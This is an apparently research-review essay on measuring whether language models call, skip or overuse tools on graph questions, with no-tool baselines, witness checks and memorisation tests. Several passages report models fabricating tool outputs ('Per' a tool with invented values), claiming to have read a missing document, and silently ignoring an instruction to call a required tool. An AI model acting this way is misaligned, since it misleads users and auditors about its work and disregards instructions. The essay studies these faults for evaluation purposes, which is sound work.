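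Models may skip some tool calls because of how the request is worded rather than because the tool is unnecessary. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb and kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. For instance, Qwen3-8B called the tool when the prompt said "write" and answered in text when it said "discuss". The researchers averaged the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at one layer across 300 pairs. Adding this difference to new "discuss"-type prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from "write"-type prompts stopped every call. In long conversations with many tools, subtracting it stopped only 37% of calls, compared with fewer than 2% for a random change of the same size.

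Gong and colleagues also analyzed the parts of the prompt and found that the instructions for formatting a tool call created most of the tendency to call, which verbs like "discuss" then suppressed. A model might similarly skip a graph tool because the question says "explain whether this graph is connected" instead of "compute". Evaluators can test this by rewording the question, whereas probing requires access to hidden states, which outside evaluators don't normally have for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

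Making a model call tools more often can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) altered the hidden states of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and gained a net 55 correct decisions about whether to call, answer, decline or ask for clarification. But when they applied the same change to 93 decisions that were already correct, 52 became wrong. They also found that changing the hidden states doesn't necessarily correct a decision in the layers where a probe reads it well.

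### Necessity, utility and affordability

A model can need help and still be better off without the tool, perhaps because it can't write a valid call or misreads the result. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the decision into three parts. Necessity is whether the model falls short of an acceptable score on its own. Utility is how much the tool changes the score, and affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost.

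They run each question without the tool, with compulsory tool use, and with the model free to choose. If *s*_NT and *s*_AT are the scores in the first two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the utility of the tool is

Δ = *s*_AT − *s*_NT

Since *s*_AT can't exceed 1, Δ can't exceed 1 − *s*_NT. A model that already gets 95% of matching questions right can gain at most 5 points from a matching tool, but it can lose far more if it often miscopies the edges. If calls carry no penalty, the model should call whenever Δ is above zero. If they do, Δ must exceed the penalty, and if the model is limited to *K* calls, it should use them on the *K* questions with the largest positive Δ.

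This normative standard describes what the model ought to do, and applying it requires hindsight. Wu and colleagues compare it with what models do when free to choose. One task asks for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities, with a web search tool available. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, needed help with 350 of them. Searching improved 44% of those descriptions but made 32% of the other 150 worse.

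In a starker example, Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 97% of word problems with large numbers and scored 0.02. When the researchers limited it to calls on 20% of the problems, it scored 0.14. The calculator was exact, but the model often used it incorrectly.

GPT-5.5 chose to search for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as when it couldn't search. When it had to search for every entity, it scored 0.86. Taking the better of the no-search and compulsory-search runs for each entity gave 0.94, but that is probably more than GPT-5.5 could achieve by deciding better when to search. Its answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two would raise the score even if searching made no difference.

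Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's hidden states to improve its decisions about calling tools. The classifiers predicted necessity fairly well but not utility, which also depends on what the tool returns and how the model handles it.

### Two views of a skipped tool

Some evaluators treat a skipped tool as a failure in itself. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents, penalizes an agent for ignoring an available tool that directly solves the problem. It also counts it as an error when an agent writes its own code to do a job reserved for a tool, even if the code works. *ToolFailBench* (2026) records a "Tool-Skip" when a task requires a tool and none runs. Two of the models it tested sometimes wrote "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible values, when no tool had run.

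This strictness is reasonable. A model can get a correct answer by luck, and people usually supply a tool because they don't want to rely on the model's own work.

The opposing view is that an unnecessary call wastes time and money, and that a correct direct answer shows good judgement. *SMART* (2025) was an early description of "tool overuse". Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, argue that unnecessary calls can also lower accuracy. On school mathematics problems that each model usually solved without tools, access to tools reduced Gemini 3's accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5% and GPT-5.2's from 99.3% to 95.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly. On problems that Gemini 3 usually failed without tools, access to them raised its accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9%.

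The way Zeng and colleagues chose the problems may exaggerate both effects. They sorted problems by the model's score without tools, so the model had probably solved some of the "simple" ones by luck, and its score on those would tend to fall on any retest. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 11 points from 98%.

Knowing what the user needs from the answer resolves much of this disagreement. If the user required the tool, skipping it is a failure to follow instructions, even if the model didn't need the tool and answered correctly. Claude Code's skips in the CodeCompass study were failures of this kind, because Paipuru's prompt told it to call the graph tool before editing. The model could reasonably say that the tool seems unnecessary, but it shouldn't silently ignore the instruction.

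Skipping a tool is also a fault when someone else has to be able to audit the answer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a charge after looking up a different charge with the same amount. The refund may be permitted and succeed, but nothing the agent looked up supports it. An answer given without calling the tool similarly lacks support in the record, and a false account of its source is worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the tool for reading a financial-aid application was missing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and then reported their conclusions as if they had read the application.

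Graph questions are unusual in that a witness can sometimes replace the tool record. If the model lists a matching of size 3 for graph A, an auditor can check it without knowing how the model found the edges. If the model claims that 2 is the maximum for graph B, the auditor also needs either the argument about odd triangles or a record of a trusted algorithm running on the right edges.

If only correctness matters, utility is the better test. Skipping the tool on graph B is good judgement for a model that always gets such graphs right. But if a model gets 500-edge graphs right 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the tool, skipping the tool on one is a fault even when the answer happens to be correct, because the model took an avoidable risk. An evaluator can estimate that risk only from repeated runs.

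### Why some studies find overuse and others find skipping

Models differ widely in how often they call a tool on the same task. When Wu and colleagues let models choose whether to search for the entities, Mistral Small 3.1 never did and Llama-3.2-3B always did. Mistral scored 0.70, but would have scored 0.83 if it had searched every time. Evaluators who tested only Mistral would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether language models neglect their tools from those who tested only Llama.

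The prompt can also affect whether a model calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool before letting it answer. The replies did not predict measured necessity well, and on arithmetic the extra question changed Qwen3-8B's decision to call on 49% of the problems. A skip rate measured with such a prompt may therefore not apply to ordinary use.

Longer tasks give models more chances to stop too soon. Llama-3.3-70B averaged almost two calls on easy single problems, but only about 2.2 on When2Tool's chains of three problems (985 calls on 450 tasks), where it got 62.4% right. When the probe steered it towards more calls, it made 1,789 and got 80.3% right. Newer models can also stop early. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, attributes 42.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's diagnosed failures to early stopping, along with 41.4% of GPT-5.4's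 and 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

A model can both overuse and neglect a tool within one set of questions. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on mathematics problems it nearly always solved alone, yet often made none on problems it almost never solved. Averaging calls over all the problems would hide both faults. They also found that calls increased by up to 65% during training when the reward depended only on the final answer, so training may account for some of the overuse.

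The CodeCompass result is compatible with tool overuse for another reason. Most of the experiments in this section offered one relevant tool, so a model that didn't call it had to answer on its own. In CodeCompass, Claude Code also had its ordinary file tools, and it could have overused them in the same trials in which it never used the graph.

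## Measuring what the model can solve with no tools

The natural first check is to remove every tool and ask the model the same questions again, as Cheng and colleagues did to judge whether tools were necessary. This no-tool run shows which questions the model could have answered alone, and a correct answer to one of those is no evidence that the tool ran. The run can't show how the model reached any particular answer.

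### Setting up the run

The two runs should differ only in the tools. The evaluator keeps the same model version, wording, written form of the graph, and limits on reasoning and output. For the run without tools, the evaluator must also remove any code runner, since a model that can run Python can write its own matching algorithm. Any sentences in the system prompt that mention the tools must be removed too, because a model told about a matching tool it can't call may refuse to answer or make up the tool's output.

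Each question needs several samples, and even ten correct answers out of ten leave the model's error rate on that question quite uncertain. A model with a 26% chance of error on each attempt would still get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

Pooling questions of the same type and similar size is more practical. For example, 50 colouring questions on 20-vertex graphs, with five samples each, give 250 answers to average. These carry less information than answers to 250 separate questions would, because samples for the same graph tend to succeed or fail together. Beyond a handful of samples per graph, the money is usually better spent on new graphs.

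How evaluators combine the samples also matters. Zhang and colleagues, who kept code out of their main tests of graph reasoning, use two measures: Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of its *k* samples is right, and Cons@k, which counts it as solved if the most common answer is right. Pass@k is a poor guide to whether a model needs tools, since a model that is right only 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight tries (1 − 0.7^8). Cons@k is stricter, but it gives the same score to a model that is right five times in eight and one that is always right. The share of correct samples is the most useful measure here.

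### Questions that are too easy to reveal tool use

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right on its own and a share *t* right when it uses the tool. If it uses the tool in a share *u* of episodes, its expected accuracy with the tool on offer is

accuracy = *u* · *t* + (1 − *u*) · *a*

When *a* is 0.98 and *t* is 1, a model that never calls the tool scores 98% and one that always calls it scores 100%. On 100 questions, chance could easily produce that difference. When *a* is 0.30 and *t* is 0.95, the scores are 30% and 95%, and a score of 70% suggests that the model used the tool in about 62% of episodes.

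That last estimate assumes that skipping the tool is unrelated to question difficulty, which is often false. A model that skips the tool only on easier questions will score higher than the formula predicts, so the evaluator will overestimate how often it used the tool. The formula is better for choosing informative questions than for counting tool calls, which the transcripts record directly.

Zhang and colleagues had three models solve graph problems both in text and by writing and running code. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority answer for the heaviest triangle (the three mutually joined nodes with the largest total weight) was right on 83% of the problems in text and 88% with code. For the minimum spanning tree (the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes), it was right on none in text and 90% with code. So a correct triangle answer is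 almost no evidence of whether Gemini ran code, while a correct spanning-tree answer at this size very probably came from code.

### Accuracy falls as the graph or its description grows

Those problems come from GrAlgoBench, a benchmark of 2,700 problems that Zhang and colleagues built by cutting pieces out of real networks, such as street maps and Wikipedia links. It has nine tasks and six size bands from 8 to 160 nodes, with 50 problems for each combination of task and size. Most models answered each problem eight times, and a few of the more expensive ones answered four times. None of the tasks is connectivity, matching or colouring. The closest is counting the nodes within *k* steps of a given node, which breadth-first search also solves.

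Most models fell below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. Qwen3-32B solved 87% of the problems at least once on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, 59% at 81 to 120, and 47% at 121 to 160. The majority answer from the reasoning version of the larger Qwen3-235B was right on 97% of problems with 31 to 50 nodes and 58% at 81 to 120. These models are from 2025, so the graphs they failed on are probably too small to make the newest models fail. The earlier NLGraph benchmark (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) stopped at 35 nodes and is now mostly of historical interest.

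Long node names can also make a graph problem harder. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the nodes' names. DeepSeek-R1 solved all the triangle problems when the description took about 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but 22% when it took about 64,000. An evaluator who labels the nodes "1, 2, 3" in one run and "Customer account 000001" in the other has therefore changed the length of the description as well as the tools. The layout seems to matter less, since models did about equally well with edge lists, adjacency lists and tables.

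The errors also give some idea of what a graph tool could fix. Zhang and colleagues used another model to label the mistakes in wrong answers. For Qwen3-32B, choosing the wrong algorithm accounted for less than 6% of the labelled errors on the two harder groups of tasks. Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm accounted for 35% in one group and 49% in the other, and misremembering the graph for more than 21% in both. A tool would remove the execution errors but not necessarily the memory errors, because the model still has to copy the graph into the call.

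### Graphs of the same size can differ in difficulty

Two graphs with eight vertices can differ greatly in how hard they are to colour. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) measured this difference on graphs of 4 to 8 vertices with 2 to 4 colours. Each model had to give a valid colouring or state that none exists, and it answered each prompt five times without tools.

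For colourable graphs, they ran a simple random method 10,000 times. It colours one vertex at a time, always using the first available colour, and stops if no colour is available. The share of successful attempts measures how easy the graph is to colour. Graph A, the ring of six, scores 100% with two colours because the method alternates colours around the ring.

They sorted the uncolourable graphs by whether the obstacle is obvious. With *k* colours, the obvious obstacle is a group of *k* + 1 vertices that are all joined to each other. With two colours, such a group is a triangle, like those in Graph B. A ring of five vertices can't be coloured with two colours either, but it has no triangle, so the obstacle is harder to spot.

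On eight-vertex graphs with four colours, OpenAI's o1-mini made errors on about 4.5% of the graphs that the random method coloured in 50% to 90% of its attempts. On graphs where the random method succeeded less than half the time, o1-mini's error rate was about 16%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 3% in the first group to 10.5% in the second. The four older-style models, including GPT-4o, were wrong more than 60% of the time in both groups. No model was perfect even on four-vertex graphs with two colours, although DeepSeek-R1 got only 2 of 315 wrong.

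The error rates are out of date, but the method of sorting graphs by difficulty is still useful. An evaluator can quickly compute the random method's success rate for any new colouring question and use it to report no-tool results separately for easy and hard graphs.

Heyman and Zylberberg also found that error rates changed when they described the same graph as friends choosing shirts for a party. Models tended to miss impossible cases more often when the prompt told them to colour the graph instead of asking whether this was possible. This is another reason to keep the wording identical in the two runs.

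### Twelve models with and without Python

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent comparison, covers harder problems and newer models. It tested twelve models on 329 problems of 39 types, first without tools and then with Python and general-purpose constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The models had to translate each problem into code themselves, so this was not a test of a ready-made graph tool.

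The prompt contains a graph in 76 of the problems. Of these, 22 are about colouring with *k* colours, 26 about finding a clique of a given size (vertices that are all joined to each other), and 22 about finding an independent set (vertices with no edges between them). Five ask for a vertex cover, a limited set of vertices that touches every edge, and one asks for a cycle through every vertex. Another 102 problems ask the model to construct a graph with certain properties. Most of the rest are puzzles about numbers or arrangements. None of the problems asks for a matching or whether a graph is connected.

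A model must either produce a solution or state that none exists. Pati and colleagues used a solver to determine in advance whether each question had a solution, and a program to check the solutions that models submitted. The middle column of the table counts a correct "yes" or "no" even if the submitted solution is invalid. The last two rows are calculated baselines, not models.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct "yes" or "no" without tools | Correct with Python |
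|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 56.8% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 49.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 42.9% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
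| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| Always "no solution" | 30.7% | 30.7% | |
| Always "yes", with no solution | 0% | 69.3% | |

Access to Python raised the score of every model except GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.5 gained 14 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52, which moved it from second-worst to fourth. How models rank without tools is therefore a poor guide to how they rank with them.

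Pati and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one of six leading models failed it, so the scores measure performance on deliberately hard problems. They ran each problem once per model and condition, which is enough to compare overall scores but not to tell which problems a model solves reliably.

Some of the gap between the two conditions comes from the settings. Each response had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and many models apparently reached it while working in text. Reaching the limit accounts for 55 of GPT-5.5's 109 failures without tools and 128 of Claude Opus 4.7's 189. With Python, those counts fell to 10 and 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without its extended reasoning mode, so its 18.5% understates what it can solve without tools. Pati and colleagues suggest that tools and longer reasoning can partly substitute for each other, which seems right. An evaluator who sets a low output limit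 will therefore make the tool look more necessary than it is.

The run with tools was also limited, to eight rounds of calls. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds, Sonnet's score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7% and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the models didn't know about either limit and might have planned differently if they had. Technical problems also lowered some models' scores. Of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 193 failures with Python, 118 involved a limit, an unreadable answer or another such problem. A low score with tools is therefore not enough to conclude that a model ignored them.

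Running a model without tools can cost more than running it with them. GPT-5.5 cost about 28 cents per problem without tools and 15 cents with them, because it wrote much longer answers when it had to work in text.

### Claiming a solution without producing one

Pati and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns of the table the witness gap. They conclude from it that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one. Sonnet gave the right "yes" or "no" on 72.0% of the problems but a fully correct answer on only 18.5%, a gap of 53.5 points. GPT-5.5's gap was about 12 points.

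That conclusion is weaker than it looks for some of the models, because 69.3% of the problems have a solution. A program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well as Sonnet in the middle column. The published percentages imply that Sonnet answered "yes" on about 220 of the 228 problems that have a solution, but "no" on only 17 of the 101 that don't. Its two success rates average about 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it may simply have been biased towards answering "yes".

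GPT-5.5 correctly answered "yes" on about 80% of the solvable problems and "no" on about 77% of the unsolvable ones, so it wasn't just repeating one answer. It produced a valid solution for 62% of the solvable problems. This 18-point gap is better evidence that finding a solution is harder than knowing that one exists.

The colouring results give reason to doubt the checker. With Python, eight of the twelve models gave the right "yes" or "no" on all 22 colouring problems, but the checker accepted only one to three colourings from each of these models for the 18 colourable graphs. GPT-5.5's colouring score fell from 41% without tools to 32% with them. It would be odd for so many models to use code to establish that a colouring exists and then fail to report it. The checker may have accepted only some valid colourings, for instance those that number the colours in order of first use. A solver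 can easily return a valid colouring that breaks such a rule, while a model working by hand tends to follow it, because it starts with colour 0 and adds new colours as needed.

In a similar example from the paper, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to arrange the numbers 0 and 1 in a sequence that met a simple condition. The checker rejected its correct sequence because the submission didn't label the variables as the checker expected. For colouring, an evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by testing whether any edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Submitting a few known solutions to the checker in different forms before testing any model is also worthwhile.

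### What a useful witness looks like

Despite these problems, asking for a witness is the simplest safeguard against lucky guesses. Graph A's six vertices can be coloured with two colours in 64 ways, only two of which are valid, so a random colouring is right about 3% of the time, compared with half the time for a random "yes" or "no". With 20 vertices and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion possible colourings.

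In MathConstraint, a correct "no" needs no proof, so a guess of "no" can earn full credit. Connectivity and matching questions can avoid this problem by requiring a proof that can be checked for either answer. To show that graph B is disconnected, a model can list the vertices 1, 2 and 3, and a checker can confirm that no edge leads out of that group. To show that a graph is connected, the model can list edges that form a tree containing every vertex.

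For a maximum matching, the model has to prove that nothing larger is possible. It can do this by naming a set of vertices *U*. Suppose that removing *U* leaves *o*(*U*) separate pieces with an odd number of vertices. Then no matching in a graph of *n* vertices can have more than

½(*n* + |*U*| − *o*(*U*))

edges, where |*U*| is the number of vertices in *U*. In graph B, *U* can be empty. The two triangles are both odd, so the limit is ½(6 + 0 − 2) = 2, which is the size of the maximum matching. A classical result, the Tutte–Berge formula, guarantees that every graph has some *U* for which the limit equals the maximum. A model that gives both a matching and a suitable *U* has proved its answer completely.

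Answers about whether a graph can be coloured with *k* colours are harder to check. A valid colouring proves a "yes", and a group of *k* + 1 mutually joined vertices proves some "no" answers. But no known type of short proof covers every uncolourable graph, so for the other "no" answers the evaluator has to rely on a solver and allow for guessing.

Requiring a witness rules out most guesses, but a model can still recall the answer or work it out in text. In another example from the paper, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to arrange the numbers 0 to 10 so that the differences between neighbours were all distinct. It had no tools, but it didn't need to search for a valid answer because it used a known pattern that alternates the smallest and largest remaining numbers: 0, 10, 1, 9, 2, 8 and so on.

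### Baselines for guessing

Always answering "no solution" scores 30.7% on MathConstraint overall, higher than three of the models scored without tools, but the score varies widely by problem type. On independent-set problems it is 95%, because only one of the 22 has a solution. Without tools, GPT-OSS-120B also scored 95% on these problems and GPT-5.5 scored 55%, so GPT-OSS-120B would seem much better than GPT-5.5 if judged on this type alone.

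Its other results suggest that it mostly answered "no". It scored 18% on colouring, where 4 of the 22 graphs are uncolourable, and 100% on vertex cover, where none of the five problems has a solution. Always answering "no" would give the same scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seems to have mostly answered "yes" on colouring. It gave the right "yes" or "no" on 82% of the graphs, which is what always answering "yes" would score, and it identified none of the uncolourable graphs.

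Questions with numerical answers need baselines too. In a dense random graph with an even number of vertices, a matching that covers every vertex almost always exists. A model can therefore usually get the size of the largest matching right by halving the number of vertices, without looking at the edges. GrAlgoBench requires only a number, not a witness such as the clique itself, and the models tested on it did best on the group of tasks that includes the largest clique and the highest degree. Guessing may explain some of the difference, because the size of a clique is usually a small whole number, which is far easier to guess than the total weight of a spanning tree. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are fairly good at systematic enumeration.

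The evaluator can compute these baselines before testing a model by applying crude rules to the questions, such as always answering "yes", always answering "no", giving the most common answer for each problem type, answering half the number of vertices for matching, or using vertex degrees to guess connectivity. If one of these rules scores 90%, a model's score of 92% shows very little, with or without a tool.

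Balancing the answers weakens these rules. The evaluator can make half the answers "yes" within each problem type and size, since a set can be balanced overall while one type is not, as with MathConstraint's independent sets. A stricter approach is to build more pairs like graphs A and B by swapping edges in larger graphs without changing any vertex's degree, solving each new graph, and keeping the pairs whose answers differ. A rule based only on counts and degrees will get exactly one answer right in each yes-or-no pair.

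### Correct answers with Python unused

Pati and colleagues don't report how many runs with tools contained no Python call, but their totals give a minimum for GPT-5.5. They also gave the models an easier set of 266 problems, on which GPT-5.5 made 111 Python calls. Even if each call was on a different problem, it ran no Python on at least 155 problems, or 58%. It got 244 of the 266 right, so at most 22 of those 155 answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 therefore ran no Python for at least 133 of its correct answers, which is more than half.

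GPT-5.5 solved 87.6% of the same problems without tools and 91.7% with Python available, so it could skip Python on most of them and still answer correctly. The prompt also described the tools as optional. An evaluator who saw only the 91.7% might credit the solvers for answers that the model mostly worked out in text. Counting every tool call would also overstate solver use, because the models could submit their final answers through a tool, and GPT-5.5 did so 83 times on this set.

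On the harder set, GPT-5.5 averaged just over two Python calls per problem, compared with 0.4 on the easier one. This is consistent with the model calling Python when it needs help, but the average doesn't show whether it skipped Python on some of the hard problems.

### Choosing sizes that still separate the models

Graph questions that the model always solves without tools can show whether it makes unnecessary calls, but its accuracy on them can't show whether it used the tool. A correct answer to a question it never solves without tools is good evidence that it used one, but the graphs in such questions may be so large that it calls the tool every time. How often it skips the tool on these graphs would then not apply to medium-sized graphs, where it is more likely to answer without the tool and be wrong. Most of the questions should therefore use graph sizes at which no-tool accuracy is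 perhaps 20% to 80%, with a few easier and harder ones for comparison.

The right graph size depends on the type of problem. Building small graphs is too easy for the leading models. In the easier MathConstraint set, where many of these problems have only about 10 vertices, GPT-5.5 solved 97% of them without tools, and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 each solved 96%. Models still differed widely at finding cliques in a given graph in the harder set, where Grok solved 81% of the problems without tools, GPT-5.5 73% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 19%. The paper's sample prompts for clique, colouring and similar problems have 20 to 30 vertices, which is a sensible starting size.

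Testing connectivity probably requires much larger graphs, because breadth-first search is a short and familiar procedure. GrAlgoBench's task of counting the nodes within *k* steps is a rough guide to the size needed. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, GPT-5 mini's majority answer was right on 13% of the problems in text and 100% with code. Newer models may well solve graphs of that size without code.

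A solver's running time is a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model. In the harder MathConstraint set, the correlation between the logarithm of solver time and no-tool accuracy was only −0.15. A small pilot is more reliable. For each problem type, an evaluator might generate 20 graphs at each of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 vertices, collect five no-tool answers per graph, and then add more sizes where accuracy falls fastest. Each new model needs its own pilot, since a size that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

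## Testing whether the answer was memorised

When a model solves a graph question with no tools, several tests can help an evaluator tell whether it recalled the answer.

### What a model may have stored

Models store facts about named graphs, such as the number of colours needed to colour the Petersen graph, and about public datasets. Cora, a citation network used in *Beyond Text* (2023), has a node for each research paper and an edge for each citation. Many tutorials mention that it has 2,708 nodes, so a model with a graph tool could give that number without opening the file.

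A model may also have memorised answers to published problems. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) takes 239 graph problems from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. People also post their solutions on these sites, so the problems and solutions may both be in a model's training data.

Learned patterns are harder to notice than memorised answers. A model trained on thousands of synthetic graph exercises may have learned how their generator numbers the vertices, or which answer is most common. It can then get a new exercise right without running an algorithm.

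### Asking the model for the graph itself

An evaluator can test whether a model has memorised a named graph by giving it the name and asking for the edges. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, did this with causal graphs, whose edges run from causes to effects. In one test, they gave models such as GPT-4 a dataset's name and its list of nodes. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if the model lists every edge and no wrong ones, and 0 if it lists no right ones. F1 was 1.00 for each of the small, famous Asia, Cancer and Earthquake graphs, 0.49 for the larger Alarm graph, and 0.00 for four graphs published after the training cut-off.

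The perfect scores do not quite prove recall, because the nodes have meaningful names, and anyone who knows some medicine would draw an edge from smoking to lung cancer. The zeros on the new graphs do not clearly rule out this explanation, because some of them may come from refusals or unusable replies. They are suspiciously low, given that a method that builds the graph from a model's general knowledge scored 0.54 on one of the new graphs. A test that gave only the dataset's name and asked for the nodes provides better evidence. The score for the Alarm dataset was 1.00, which is hard to explain except by recall.

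Recall also varies by model. The model tested in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly but returned an empty list for Alarm. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B listed all seven nodes of a public graph, while Llama-3.1-8B listed one. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the test for each model.

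Most benchmark graphs have no name, but an evaluator can test whether a model has memorised one by showing it the start of the published edge list and asking it to continue. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes such a test on well-known riddles. After seeing the first 40% of each text, models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The test should work even better on random graphs, because a model is very unlikely to guess a dozen random edges in the right order. As a control, the evaluator can make the same request for unseen graphs from the same generator. A model that fails to continue the list may still have memorised the answer.

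Searching the training data would be more direct. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches web-scale text for benchmark questions, and most of the contaminated entries it found also included the answer. But outsiders can't search the training data of closed models. Other methods try to infer exposure from the probabilities a model assigns to a text, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak for modern models.

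### Generating fresh graphs

The evaluator generates new graphs, solves them with a trusted algorithm, keeps them private and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the published graphs. New graphs are easy to generate at twenty vertices, where the 190 possible edges give 2^190, or about 10^57, different edge sets. But only 156 graphs on six vertices differ in more than their labels, so a newly generated six-vertex graph is probably already in a catalogue.

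A lower score on fresh graphs suggests that memorised answers raised the published score. It could also mean that the new graphs are larger, denser or harder, or that their descriptions are longer. To rule out these differences, evaluators can use the published benchmark's own generator and settings or, if those aren't available, match the size, number of edges and balance of answers.

Errors in the new answer key can also produce a drop in accuracy. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the programs that generate and solve their graph tasks. About 20% of the solver programs contained errors, which human reviewers had to find. If the key had not been corrected, a model that solved the old and new sets equally well would have appeared to have memorised the old set.

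If a model correctly answers a question about a fresh graph without calling its tool, it didn't recall that graph's answer, but it may have searched the graph in its written reasoning or guessed. Larger graphs make a successful written search less likely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, working in text, scored 31.7% on graphs with 10 nodes and 0.5% on graphs with 10,000.

### Relabelling vertices and shuffling edges

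Vertex numbers are arbitrary, so changing them doesn't change the correct answer. In graph A, the ring of six, the evaluator could replace 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. The edge list then reads 4-1, 1-6, 6-2, 2-5, 5-3, 3-4. The graph is still a ring, so all its answers stay the same. Shuffling changes only the order of the edges in the list. A model that recalled the answer from the exact text should do worse after either change.

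However, relabelling can also lower a model's accuracy on graphs it has never seen. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Lost in Serialization* on 49 graph tasks, with 100 graphs per task and ten random relabellings of each graph. They tested Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, versions of those models given extra training on graph tasks (G1), and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss models. Relabelling lowered accuracy more for G1 than for the original Qwen models.

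In the matching task, for example, the graphs are bipartite, meaning that their vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups. The benchmark always numbered the vertices in one group from 1 to some *x* and those in the other from *x* + 1 upwards. G1 could learn to rely on that numbering, which relabelling destroys. The drop therefore shows that G1 depended on a pattern, but not that it had stored answers to particular questions.

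Herbst and colleagues sorted the edges again after each relabelling, so a change in edge order could not explain the drop. They tested shuffling separately, and it hurt G1's performance most when the graph was given as an edge list. Shuffling is a weaker test of memory than relabelling because it makes the question harder without changing the answer. A vertex's neighbours are mostly listed together when the edges are sorted, but the model has to scan the whole list to find them when the edges are shuffled.

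The best control is to relabel fresh graphs as well. Suppose relabelling lowers a model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on published graphs and by 10 on fresh ones. Memory of the published graphs can then account for only about 2 points of the 12-point drop, and the rest is sensitivity to labels.

In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) asked models whether two graphs were the same apart from their labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected every pair of different graphs but recognised at most 0.2% of relabelled copies. Relabelling may have confused it, or it may have answered "no" to nearly everything. Testing it on copies with the original labels would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do this.

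Changing the format raises a similar problem when a model writes its own code. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) distinguish between reciting a program almost word for word, rebuilding a known algorithm, and working out a new solution. They asked 15 models to write well-known algorithms, including 24 graph problems. Pass rates fell by more than 10 points when the input changed from an edge list to an adjacency matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of vertices. They interpret this as a failure to retrieve a known algorithm in an unfamiliar form. Pass rates may also have fallen because a matrix gives the model more chances to make a coding mistake.

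### Small edits that change the answer

Evaluators can also change a few edges so that the old answer becomes wrong. For example, replacing two edges turns graph A into graph B. A model that repeats memorised answers for A when given B will get connectivity, matching and colouring all wrong in a predictable way. A and B are too well known for a real test, but larger edge-swapped pairs would work.

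*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how editing mathematics questions can help distinguish memory from reasoning. A model that reasons should change its answer when an edit changes the question's meaning, and keep it when a paraphrase preserves the meaning. A model that relies on memory may instead keep its old answer after the edit and fail after the paraphrase.

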